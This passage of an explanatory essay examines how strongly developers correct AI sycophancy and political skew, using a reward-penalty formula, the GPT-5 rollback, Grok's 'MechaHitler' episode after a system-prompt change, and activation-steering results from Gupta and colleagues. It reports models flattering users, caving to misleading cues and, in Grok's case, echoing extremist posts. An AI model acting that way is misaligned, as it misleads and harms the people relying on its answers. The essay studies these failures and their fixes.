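In training, nobody sets the correction strength λ directly. Developers usually reward the answers they want while penalising the model for moving away from its earlier version. If r is the reward for an answer and β is the weight of the penalty, the best the training can do is to make

new probability of the answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β).

A smaller β means a stronger correction. Suppose balanced answers earn a reward of 1 and one-sided answers earn 0. The model starts out giving balanced answers 20% of the time when asked whether to tax the rich more, and 1% of the time when asked whether vaccines cause autism, where a balanced answer would be false balance.

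| Penalty weight β | Balanced answers on taxing the rich | Balanced answers on vaccines and autism |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 60% |

A mild correction does almost no damage to the vaccine answers but leaves most of the tax answers one-sided. A strong correction fixes the tax answers but ruins the vaccine answers. A developer who looked only at the tax column would choose the last row. It is better to reward balance only on questions where balance is right, which requires someone to classify the questions first. Real training only approximates this formula, and a model may also apply what it learns on one topic to another.

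Companies rarely publish how they decide how strongly to correct a skew. They seem to try a version, look at test scores and listen to complaints, then adjust. After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a less sycophantic model, many users found it cold. Within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and made GPT-5 warmer. Complaints are useful evidence about tone, but people who miss being flattered will complain even when the correction is the right size.

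The strength of the correction can depend on what a user pays. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a notice from 29 October 2026 about an update to GPT-6 that makes its answers shorter and less flattering. The update applies to people on the free and cheapest plans. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limit.

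A system prompt is quicker to change than a model's training but harder to calibrate, because a written instruction can't be set to an intermediate strength. In July 2025 xAI wanted to correct what it saw as a left-wing skew in Grok, and instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line and apologised. It blamed a change, live for 16 hours, that had reintroduced old instructions, including one to tell it like it is without fear of offending the politically correct. xAI said these instructions had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users.

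### Subtracting a bias from the model's activity

Researchers who intervene inside a model while it runs can set the strength of the intervention as a number. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with five small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue might be a user's remark that she believes the answer is C, a distracting argument, examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier reply in which the model chose C.

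They kept the questions that a model got right without the cue, and compared its internal activity when it gave in to the cue with its activity when it resisted. The difference between the two averages is a direction, d, in the model's internal space. To correct the model, they subtracted a fixed amount of it at every layer just before the answer:

h′ = h − αd,

where h is the model's internal state and α is the strength.

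The target here is the answer the model would have given without the cue. Gupta and colleagues chose the strength α separately for each model so that at least 90% of its correct answers stayed correct. At that strength, the method corrected 7% to 20% of the errors the cues had caused. Subtracting a random direction of the same size corrected less than 5%, so the method's direction is related to the bias.

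The gain is small compared with the loss of correct answers that the limit allows. Suppose a model sees 1,000 misleading cues, resists 700 and gives in to 300. Recovering 20% of the errors would restore 60 answers, while losing the full 10% of the correct ones would spoil 70. If the model had given in to half of the cues, the same correction would restore 100 answers and spoil 50. At these rates, the correction restores more answers than it spoils only if the model gives in more than half as often as it resists. At a recovery rate of 7%, the model would have to give in more often than it resists. A model that lost less than 10% of its correct answers would do better.

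Subtracting the same αd in every case is a uniform shift, so a question where the cue barely influenced the model gets as large a correction as one where the cue influenced it heavily. The early correction to word embeddings avoided this by removing from each word exactly as much of the gender direction as that word had.

One direction also doesn't cover every bias. Gupta and colleagues found that the user's suggestion and the fake earlier reply have different directions, even though both put an answer in front of the model. In Llama these directions point partly opposite ways, so subtracting one could strengthen the other bias.

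The bias seems to come mostly from the training that turns a model into an assistant. Gupta and colleagues ran the same questions through earlier versions of these models that had only learned to predict text. Llama's earlier version gave in 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for the finished assistant. In three other families, the earlier version gave in less than 4% as often as the assistant. Only Qwen's earlier version gave in more often than the assistant, possibly because its makers had used assistant models to filter and write some of its training text.

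This suggests that training meant to move a model toward its target can also create a skew. The skew may partly reflect a general willingness to follow instructions, but only the user's suggestion resembles an instruction, and the finished models were swayed by the other cues too. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so the results may not carry over to today's large reasoning models.

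### When the correction goes too far

Gupta and colleagues left out the questions where the cue pointed to the right answer. That makes sense for finding the direction, but it means a model that ignored every hint, including correct ones, would look perfectly corrected. Many tests of sycophancy have the same problem, which matters because users are often right.

OpenAI's written rule avoids overcorrecting. The model shouldn't change its stance "solely to agree with the user", so it can still change when the user has a point. But it is difficult to reward the model for making that distinction.

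In Ma, Zou and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, training a model to stand firm made it give in to empty objections 33 percentage points less often, but accept good corrections about 50 points less often. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common the two situations are. If q is the share of exchanges in which the model is wrong and the user has good evidence, and the rest are empty objections to correct answers, the training helps overall only when

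33(1 − q) > 50q,

which means that q has to be below about 40%.

A chatbot that helps students with arithmetic may be well below that line, since most of their objections will probably be mistaken. One that helps doctors with their own patients could easily be above it, because a doctor who objects has usually seen something in the notes or at the bedside that the model hasn't. Identical training would therefore improve the first chatbot and make the second worse. The calculation also treats both errors as equally bad. If accepting a false objection could lead to a dangerous dose, a developer might want the firmer model even where users are usually right.
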